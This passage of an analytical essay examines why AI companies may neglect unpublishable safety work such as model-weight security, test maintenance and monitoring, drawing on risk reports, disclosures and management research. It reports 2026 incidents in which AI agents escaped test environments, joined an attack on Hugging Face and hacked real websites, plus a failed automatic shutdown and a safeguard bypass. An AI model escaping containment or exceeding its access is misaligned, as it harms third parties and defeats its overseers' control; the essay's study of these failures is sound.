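Anthropic's own account is harder to dismiss, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. In August 2026 it published a risk report, which is a company's written argument about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in the report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. Its safeguards were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers using chains of previously unknown software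 flaws. Anthropic added that no other leading developer's security was good enough either, which softens the admission, and that it was investing heavily to reach that standard.

The team grew a lot while the estimated level barely moved. A company with more offices, staff and data centres has more to defend, so much of the new effort may have gone into staying at the same level. The two estimates also come from different people using different methods, so a real improvement of half a level could easily have gone unnoticed.

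Published plans do not reach the top of the scale. On his blog AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed three companies' safety policies then in force and concluded that the companies promised only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to about SL4, with the highest for models that do AI research almost without humans. OpenAI had a "High" standard but didn't name the attackers it should stop, and Stein-Perlman thought its contents looked like SL2 or slightly better. Anthropic promised eventual protection against states but had not yet specified how.

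| Company | Evidence on security staff | Estimated level, late 2026 | Level in the plans Stein-Perlman read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A few dozen in early 2024; recruited for 33 insider-threat jobs in 2026 | At or just below SL3 | Protection against states, with no details yet |
| OpenAI | Recruited for 22 insider-threat jobs in 2026 | At or just below SL3 | No attacker named |
| Google DeepMind | No comparable count | No comparable estimate | SL2 to about SL4 |

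The companies have since revised these policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the newer frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as more complete, but finds that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

Stein-Perlman attributes the missing SL5 plans to competition. He expects SL5 to be very burdensome, mainly because it would slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would fall behind. In the policies he read, OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on others doing the same.

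He doesn't blame individual companies for this. In another post on AI Lab Watch, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he judged SL3 appropriate for the models of the time and argued that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would rush it. If so, society might want all companies to reach SL5 together but not want any one of them to do it first. He still wants companies to prepare, because moving to SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. Some of that preparation has begun outside the companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres.

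Secrecy also makes it harder for competing companies to keep an agreement to all spend more on security. As Stein-Perlman points out, a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to. Each company therefore has reason to suspect that its rivals are spending too little. This problem is separate from the lack of public credit, and would remain even if customers, recruits and politicians did not care about security.

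### What the accounts leave out

Anthropic disclosed much more about its accounts on October 26, 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company submits before selling shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows them to spend money on protecting strangers, but it doesn't show how much they do spend.

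They could afford to use it. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. Rijo reports that the amended filing includes $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Rijo also reports that $5 billion of spending on short-term computing turned one quarter's profit into a $567 million operating loss. Neither Rijo's headline figures nor Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways include a budget for safety or security. Accounting rules don't require companies to report one, and a company can include a security engineer's salary with thousands of others under research or administration.

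An invented example shows how little company accounts can reveal about safety work. Revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million imply operating costs of about $17.6 billion for the quarter. If Anthropic employed 300 people on hidden safety work at $1 million each a year, they would cost $75 million a quarter, or 0.4% of the total. The company could double or abolish that team without anyone noticing from the accounts. Readers also couldn't compare Anthropic's effort with OpenAI's, or tell whether new safety money went to papers or patches.

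Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget. A third of $17.6 billion a quarter is almost $5.9 billion, more than the cost of the short-term computing that pushed Anthropic into a loss. He admitted that his estimate was not well calibrated, and he made it when AI companies were spending far less. Guarding ten times as many chips probably doesn't cost ten times as much, so the true share may have fallen.

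But if Stein-Perlman is right that the main drawback of SL5 is slower development, it would not appear in any security budget. Researchers would wait longer for access and models would come out later, so the company would lose revenue. Even if a company published its security spending, the figure would leave out what probably matters most to its managers when they decide against SL5.

Mowshowitz also thinks that the filing downplays both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the filing is evidence about how much credit the company expects to get for safety work. Anthropic has often presented itself to the public as unusually careful, but a prospectus is written for potential investors, some of whom may see expensive precautions as a reason to pay less for shares.

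### Six per cent of the computing power

The nearest thing to a published safety budget is a figure for computing power from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposes regular disclosures. EconoTimes's *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the company estimated safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20. Research driven by AI itself used about 12%.

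The 6% figure is a poor measure of work that cannot be published. Patching laptops, vetting suppliers and interviewing suspected leakers use hardly any computing power. Production monitoring can use a great deal, but it runs alongside customers' use of the models, so much of it may not be counted as research and development. The 6% probably consists mostly of experiments and tests, many of them publishable. It also covers a single week, and a large training run could change the percentage even if safety staffing stayed the same. For the same reasons, comparing it with the 20% overhead reported for OpenAI's new monitoring would not show that OpenAI puts more effort into safety.

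More detailed disclosure could separate out at least one kind of hidden work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs on its chips and label it by type of work, with a separate label for monitoring. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, and Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, but it would be less useful for tracking a category that might itself take up only a few per cent of compute.

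### Missing papers and missing work

Publications are easier to count than budgets. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities, and sorted them into eight categories. Because one paper can have dozens of authors, they credited each institution only with its share of each paper.

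"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" found that company research increasingly concentrates on work done before a model's release, especially training models to behave as intended and testing them. It also found that companies' attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, has declined.

The count doesn't show that companies neglect production monitoring, because it misses unpublished work. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents that companies release with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. That makes sense for a study of research, but system cards are one of the few places where companies describe some of the work they don't otherwise publish.

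One of the study's own examples suggests that some safety work doesn't appear in research papers. Strauss and colleagues describe how Anthropic documented people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts, and they criticise the company for not investing in corresponding research. They may be right about the research, but somebody at Anthropic had to be monitoring how the models were used to detect these cases.

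High-stakes uses were the topic of only 6% of university papers, compared with 4% of company papers. Universities have no commercial models to monitor and no product sales to protect, so the gap would be much larger if commercial motives were the main reason companies publish so little on these uses. Most of the shortage must have some other cause. A likely one is access to data, since universities can't study the user logs and incident reports that such research needs. Companies keep these records and can study them without publishing.

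The count is better evidence about rewards, because it shows which safety work outsiders get to see and therefore which work can earn public credit. That supports only part of the multitask argument. To show that effort also moves towards the rewarded work, as it did in the nursing homes, we would need to know what the staff who did not publish were doing.

### Tests that wear out

The evidence on evaluation maintenance is mostly testimony. In 2026, several outside testers described their difficulties to Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Some now get days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

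Pre-release testing is short of time and access more than money. A company could fix much of this without hiring anyone, by releasing the model two weeks later. That delay could cost far more than the testers do, so a tight schedule can leave too little time for testing even when its budget looks generous.

Good tests are getting expensive as well. Models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the scores no longer show which is better. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, called this "a crisis in benchmarking" and suggested that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Chris Canal's firm, EquiStamp, received a request to build a harder version of a popular test, in which models must find serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean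 governments.

At those prices, a test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone built the rest of it. It would also wear out as the flaws became public. Anthropic or OpenAI could pay this easily, but a small testing firm might not. One leading AI company brushed the problem aside, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. (Canal sells tests, so he has an interest in persuading companies that good ones are worth paying for.)

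Cisco responded to the problem by building its own test, because it had no better way to measure its new security models. That fits the theory fairly well. A company pays for a new test when its own product depends on one, and it can then announce the test. None of these accounts describes a company announcing that it had repaired an old test. However, the accounts come mainly from outside testers, and they don't show how many people inside AI companies maintain tests, or whether any of them left that work to write papers.

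### How much neglect this supports

The evidence for neglect is strongest by the public-interest standard, especially for weight security. Anthropic has conceded that its protection falls short of what its own models require. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser quoted by Faisal, sees a mismatch between how the companies talk about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thinks the government should require more of them. She may well be right, but outsiders can't measure the mismatch without published budgets. Low effort also doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Some of it would remain for years even if the companies doubled their spending, because experienced people are scarce and new data centres take time to secure.

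The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies' security is as good as their own interests require. Ladish thought in 2024 that those interests might be enough to get companies to SL3. Nearly three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just short of it, despite having enormous sums to spend. That seems late, given that their most valuable possession is a set of files. But the rise in recruitment and pay is what one would expect if managers had noticed the problem and were trying to catch up.

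There is almost no evidence on whether hidden work gets the same resources as publishable work. Anthropic's insider-threat recruitment grew about 2.4 times in a year. If its recruitment of publishing researchers grew at the same rate, secrecy made no visible difference, but if it grew fivefold, there would be some reason to suspect that hidden work was neglected. The comparison needs both figures from the same company, and only the insider-threat figure is available.

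Pay might provide a better test. An engineer who could do publishable or hidden work equally well would probably ask for more money to do the hidden work, because it wouldn't build her public reputation. A company would then have to pay extra for hidden work, or leave the posts empty for longer, even if its managers valued both kinds equally. The pay gap between equally qualified people would roughly measure how much the missing credit is worth to them. Insider-threat posts that stay open at $500,000 a year are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with a shortage of people who have eight years' experience and a security clearance. The companies' hiring records could help distinguish between these explanations.

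## Do incidents bring the money that prevention does not?

A company's hiring records could show what it pays for hidden safety work, but managers also need to know whether the work succeeds, and they have to judge that mostly from what doesn't happen. In the earlier theft example, spending $50 million cut the chance of losing the model weights from 10% to 5%. If those are yearly chances, the probability of five years without a theft is 77% with the spending and 59% without it, so a manager learns very little from five such years about what the money achieved. It would take about 43 years without a theft for that record to be ten times as likely with the spending as without it.

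The security team can report how many flaws it patched and how many intruders it blocked, but nobody knows which of them would have led to a theft. A successful attack is much easier to interpret. Managers may therefore underfund prevention until it fails, even at a company that doesn't care about public credit.

### How firefighting starves maintenance

Repenning and Sterman (2001) did more than a dozen case studies over a decade, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to find out why firms so often abandon improvements that work. Their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. It describes a loop that begins with ordinary pressure to deliver.

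A factory's output depends on how many hours people work and how much each hour produces, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. Maintenance, training and fixing the root causes of defects build capability slowly, while wear and change constantly reduce it. When output falls short of the target, managers usually tell people to work harder, which helps at once, rather than give them time to improve the process, which may take months or years to show results and may fail.

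People first give up their breaks and stay late. When they run out of spare hours, they cut back on maintenance. Output rises again because machines that should be off for servicing are still running, and for a while nothing gets worse. Then breakdowns increase and output falls below the target. Managers press harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The loop can also run in the other direction, since fewer breakdowns give mechanics more time to prevent the next ones, but the firm has to accept lower output first.

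Managers in the trap tend to draw the wrong lesson. Suppose they want six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training. The managers see only the six hours, so they think their pressure worked three times as well as it did. When the machines break down months later, they blame the workers and press them again. They also promote people who rescue late projects, and those people favour others like themselves once they are in charge.

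The chemical company Du Pont found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the leaders in its industry, yet its plants ran 10–15% less. Its mechanics were too busy with repairs to prevent breakdowns. Plants that then joined a planned maintenance programme cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not join. Nobody assigned the plants at random, so the better-run ones may have joined first.

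Much hidden safety work would be as easy to postpone as servicing a pump. An engineer who skips a review of access permissions to get a model out on time will probably notice no difference that quarter. OpenAI lists "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among the cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades. Du Pont's neglect of maintenance cost the company money, so it was against the company's own interest.

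### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

The public seems to have a similar bias. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. The spending was either relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, or preparedness, such as flood defences. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

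Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, yet they estimated that a dollar of it prevented, on average, more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The next dollar would probably prevent less, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. The federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

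Poor visibility only partly explains this. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, so they may simply have been rewarding payments they received. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did, although people could hardly have missed it. Large preparedness projects, which are presumably easier to notice than small ones, did no better.

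An AI company that responds well to an incident pays most of the public nothing, so it may not earn much gratitude. Fear of blame, regulation or another incident is a more likely reason for it to spend money afterwards.

### From July to November 2026

AI companies had to respond to a run of incidents in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down.

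On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported more cases, in which its models had gone beyond the limits of tests run by two outside organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another company's. Its staff noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, a security testing company, a mistake in the set-up connected a test to the internet. A model then broke into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

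Meta disclosed a similar case, also caused by an outside tester's set-up mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access after someone accidentally connected them to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The cases at Irregular, Meta and Anthropic all began with the kind of test-environment error that evaluation maintenance is meant to catch.

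OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also extended monitoring to uses of its models it had previously considered less risky, and told staff to pause any suspicious activity they could not show to be a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company does not plan to bill customers for the extra computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

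On September 20, 33 days after that announcement, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, though it was not supposed to have access to the live internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

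OpenAI had already written a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument about risks) for this training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Writing the assumptions down in advance made it easier to see what to fix.

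Three further changes followed. On September 28, OpenAI proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline training environment and how OpenAI had used its own strongest models to attack it. By November 18, OpenAI was training frontier models with no live internet connection and could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

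The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system orders the halt. In September, 15 minutes passed before monitoring flagged the breach, so an immediate order and a working halt would have ended the run after about 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 45 minutes. Any further gain has to come from faster detection or from keeping the model offline.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover such testing because of its research exemption.

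If they are wrong, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue pace, more than a hundred times what its 33 new insider-threat staff might earn in a year. A fine that size would make the company pay for some of the harm it causes to strangers. It might also make companies slower to admit to incidents, except where the law requires them to report.

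### Does the money go to the right place?

One could read these months as neglect correcting itself. OpenAI had already promised in its main safety policy to "halt further development" of a model at the highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) pointed out in July, but it paused only after incidents. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, in an industry where delay is probably the main drawback of tighter security. Anthropic meanwhile told reporters that it had no need to slow down, so in Repenning and Sterman's terms, OpenAI took its machine out of service while a rival kept its own running.

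Testing deserves part of the credit. The second of OpenAI's two reasons for its August changes was early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the highest risk level for hacking ability. That evidence came from evaluating the model, before it had caused any known harm. However, OpenAI reached this conclusion on August 7, when the first restrictions were already in place.

The new controls are also broader than the failures that prompted them. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A safety case also has to cover risks that have not yet caused an incident.

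A less favourable reading is that the money goes towards preventing a repeat of the last failure. After July OpenAI strengthened isolation and monitoring, and after September it fixed the halt and took training offline. All of these controls target escaping agents. Taking training offline probably also makes the weights harder to steal, but it would do little to stop a bribed employee. OpenAI's estimated security level in December was still no higher than SL3.

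Something similar happened to American disaster spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Healy and Malhotra report that spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, the year before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Over the same period, total preparedness spending doubled to $3.55 per person because of grants to fire departments that were mostly meant for terrorism preparedness.

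Interest in flood defences then rose briefly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real drop was probably smaller. Ordinary disasters didn't have even this temporary effect on spending. Counties that had suffered more damage did not get significantly more preparedness money.

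Recruitment at AI companies fits this pattern less neatly. OpenAI and Anthropic each recruited more than twice as many insider-threat staff in 2026 as in 2025, although the escapes had nothing to do with disloyal employees. Managers evidently pay for some prevention without a public incident to prompt them, at least when their own secrets are at risk.

The incidents seem to have corrected some of the neglect of agent containment, where OpenAI accepted large costs that it had not accepted before. There is no comparable sign that they raised spending on weight security. It is also unclear whether the new effort will last, because training resumed only about two months ago. A member of Du Pont's team predicted that "as soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away", and company-wide cost cuts later weakened the programme. A better test would be whether OpenAI still spends as much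 on monitoring after a year or two without an escape.

### When prevention gets the blame

People sometimes notice preventive work only when it causes trouble. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the US National Security Agency to patching. Organisations were hurrying to fix software flaws that AI had found, and a hurried fix can break the system it protects. The patches may also have prevented a break-in, but nobody can show that they did.

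This gives a cautious manager a reason to wait. If she installs the patch and the system fails, people will blame her that day. If she delays, she will probably face no consequences, and if someone does attack, the attacker will take much of the blame.

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, shows how managers can get through this stage. When the refinery adopted planned maintenance in 1994, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Managers continued because they had played a simulation game, developed at Du Pont, in which costs rise before they fall. Over the following years, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58. Repenning and Sterman put the total gain at $43 million a year, for a programme that cost $320,000 a year. Those figures come largely from people who worked on the programme.

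### Losses that nobody can undo

Lima's pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, so its managers had many breakdowns to learn from and could measure the improvement. OpenAI could learn from the July and September incidents because it could still stop the agents and change the environment. It could do neither with stolen weights, because a thief would run the model on his own computers, where OpenAI's 35-second halt has no effect, and could make any number of copies.

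Suppose a company has a 10% chance of such a theft each year, and that the first theft would prompt it to spend enough to cut the annual chance to 2%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 65%, the same as if the company learnt nothing, because it spends more only after the first theft. If the company spent the extra money from the start, the chance would be 18%. Learning from incidents would still protect later models, and rivals might learn from the theft too, but the thief would keep the first stolen model.

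Companies therefore need to learn how their weights could be stolen before a theft happens. Near misses can help, although a manager may conclude from a harmless one that the defences are good enough. Staged attacks are more dependable, because the company can choose when to run them and what to attack. When OpenAI's models attacked its new training environment, they found weaknesses that the company could fix before it resumed frontier training. A red team could look for weaknesses in weight security by trying to steal the weights. If it succeeded, managers would have the kind of evidence that five years without a theft can't provide.

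## What credit does hidden safety work already earn?

A red team that manages to steal its employer's model weights gives managers evidence they can act on. The company can also tell outsiders that it ran the exercise, how long the attack took and whether it has since fixed the vulnerability, without revealing how the attackers got in. So hidden work can earn some public credit, and this is the weakest point in the argument that it is neglected. If companies already publish the parts that are safe to share, business customers insist on proof of good security, and executives understand the danger without public praise, the missing credit may hardly affect budgets.

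### Published in part

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models it released in April 2025, is a typical case of partial publication. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reviews OpenAI's disclosures about o3 item by item. The card gives results from biology and hacking tests for both the version meant for release and a version not trained to refuse requests, so readers can see how much the refusals achieve. It names several outside assessors, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI left out the assessors' terms of work, any payments to them, and the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests of its safeguards.

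The same card reports a flaw of the kind red teams look for: some business customers could have used the standing instructions they give a model to get round its safeguards. OpenAI described the problem and the training that counters it, but did not release its test prompts. Outsiders can get more credit for finding security flaws. OpenAI pays them between $200 and $20,000 per flaw, though not for phrasings that merely get a model to misbehave, and it may let them publish once it has fixed the flaw. An employee who finds the same flaw gets a salary and probably no public mention.

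Production monitoring gives companies more vivid material to publish. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with regular reports on malicious uses that it has disrupted, and Anthropic has published cases of its own. These reports show outsiders some of the monitoring teams' successes. But CRFM looked for OpenAI's rules on reporting misuse, including how fast the company responds and when it discloses the results, and found none. Readers can't tell from the published cases how many the company found in total.

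OpenAI has also described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to the Future of Life Institute, a strong reasoning model reads each agent's full history, including its written reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may break security rules or go against what the user wanted. The system covers all "standard" internal coding agents. That wording allowed for exceptions, which OpenAI reduced after the Hugging Face attack.

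The frankest recent summary of weight security is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company named the kinds of attacker its defences were not designed to stop. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact the public version of such a report, but a large number of employees see all of it. Those readers matter for the neglect argument because a security engineer may care more about the respect of several hundred colleagues than the respect of strangers, and she can earn her colleagues' respect through the full report without helping an attacker.

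Most of these publications describe an outcome, such as a test score, a fixed flaw or a fraud ring that the company shut down. The weekly work behind it, such as reviewing access logs or repairing a broken test, seldom gets a publication of its own. Partial publication therefore gives most credit to work that produces a distinct outcome. Even these publications may become less common. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which cannot build public trust on its own.

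### Certificates that customers ask for

Business customers have another way to reward security they can't inspect. Many ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls under rules set by the AICPA, the American accountants' body. The supplier describes the system to be examined and the controls that protect it, such as how managers approve access and how quickly they remove it when someone leaves. The accountant then checks the evidence. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. If an important control failed, the accountant can qualify the opinion or give an adverse one.

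A full SOC 2 report describes a supplier's controls and test results in detail, so suppliers normally show it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. That makes SOC 2 a well-established way to earn credit for unpublished work. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, procurement teams demand the report, sales teams hurry to get it, and buyers then relax and move on. An AI company that wants to sell to banks therefore has a strong reason to pay for the controls.

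But SOC 2 rewards only some of the security that matters here. The report doesn't place a company on a scale like RAND's, because the audit doesn't assess which attackers the controls would stop. An auditor can confirm that staff review access logs every month without checking whether a foreign intelligence service would show up in them. The company also chooses the scope, so a clean opinion on the service that customers use may not cover the computers where researchers train the next model. The security advisory firm IANS similarly argues in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that the report covers selected controls for a limited time and was never a guarantee of security.

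The report also largely excludes model behaviour. A company could pass every control and still have an agent that deceives its users or breaks out of a test. The AICPA seems aware of this gap. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it is piloting a separate certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and expects a full launch in early 2027.

A certificate can also be worth less than it appears. Delve, a start-up that had raised $32 million, sold software that helps companies obtain certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous group of former customers, writing as DeepDelver in *Delve*, accused the company of inventing evidence of board meetings and security tests, and of using auditors who signed whatever it gave them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the group's claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.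 Delve denied the accusations.

Delve's customers included LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool for connecting software to AI models. *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* (Apostol) reports that LiteLLM had SOC 2 and another common security certificate when attackers slipped password-stealing malware into it. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to train AI models, confirmed that attackers had reached it through LiteLLM. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported that a hacking group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The Record lists OpenAI among Mercor's customers. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

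The breach does not prove that LiteLLM's certificates were false. The malware came in through other software that LiteLLM relied on, and an honest audit might have missed the danger. Either way, companies that trusted the certificates learnt very little from them about the risk they were taking.

Unreliable certificates still have some value. In the earlier example, a bank would pay $1 million a year for protection that costs its supplier $600,000. If the bank thinks 80% of certified suppliers provide it, it will pay up to $800,000, and an honest supplier covers its costs. If that share falls below 60%, the honest supplier loses money again. A cheat with a forged report does better than the honest supplier at any price, so auditors have to make forgery difficult as well as rare. The AICPA has work to do on this. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy,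 describes new guidance for the accountants who check other firms' SOC 2 work.

### Work that executives understand

Executives, not customers or newspapers, approve security budgets, and they may fund work on a problem they understand even if nobody outside the company ever hears about the solution.

Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who writes about AI risk, distinguishes between "legible" and "illegible" safety problems. Company leaders and policymakers understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to release a model, or allow its release, while the problem is plainly unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or commonly overlooked, so they may go ahead without noticing it. Dai thinks researchers and funders also tend to miss illegible problems, which are therefore more neglected.

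Leaders' understanding of a problem depends little on whether their company can publish its work on it. Weight security is among the least publishable kinds of safety work, but any executive can grasp that someone might steal the files the business depends on. Court cases and leak investigations remind executives of this risk with no extra work by the security team. This may explain why OpenAI pays insider-risk investigators so well, even though they will probably never write a paper about their work. For weight security, the argument that a lack of credit leads to a lack of funding looks fairly weak.

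Evaluation maintenance is nearly the reverse, because someone first has to explain to the executive how a test can go wrong. When a test stops working, no alarm goes off and its results still appear on the chart. If those results are reassuring, they are unlikely to make anyone suspicious.

Critics of Dai's argument doubt that leaders hold back just because they understand a problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Understanding a danger also gives executives no reason to spend money to prevent other people's losses. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic presumably understand theft by states very well, yet outside estimates put both companies' security no higher than SL3.

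Dai also concludes that solving legible problems can do harm by removing a reason to wait. On this view, excellent weight security might persuade a board to build a dangerous model sooner. The worry has some merit, but it is weaker here than for most safety work, because security also protects against the theft of a model that the company has decided never to release.

He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Some hidden work does this inside a company, for example when a red team steals the model's weights. Evaluation staff could do something similar by running an old test alongside the repaired one and showing managers how much the results differ.

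### How ratings score what they cannot see

Public ratings could give companies a reason to do more than their executives would otherwise fund. The two best-known ones mostly reward disclosure.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only 9 had stayed the same. A company earns one of the points by describing specific steps it takes to protect its model weights from theft, or by disclosing that it takes none. OpenAI earned this point by citing a blog post about secure infrastructure.

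Suppose three companies apply for that point. One has excellent defences but doesn't describe them, one has ordinary defences and describes them, and one has no defences and admits it. The first company gets nothing and the other two get a point each. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but it gives nobody a reason to improve their defences.

The point is also small compared with what a company can gain through paperwork. Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional scores and discussed them, and the companies' replies raised the average score by 9.71 points. A company could therefore improve its rank more by hiring someone to answer the questions carefully than by hiring another security engineer.

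Large AI companies don't seem to try to rank high. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. The three top scorers, led by IBM with 95, all sell mainly to businesses. That fits the SOC 2 example, since business customers are the outsiders most likely to ask detailed questions before they pay.

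The Future of Life Institute's Safety Index, the best-known safety ranking, tries to judge safety rather than openness. Seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, an important kind of hidden work, because they rarely disclose this spending. The spending therefore earns no direct credit in the index.

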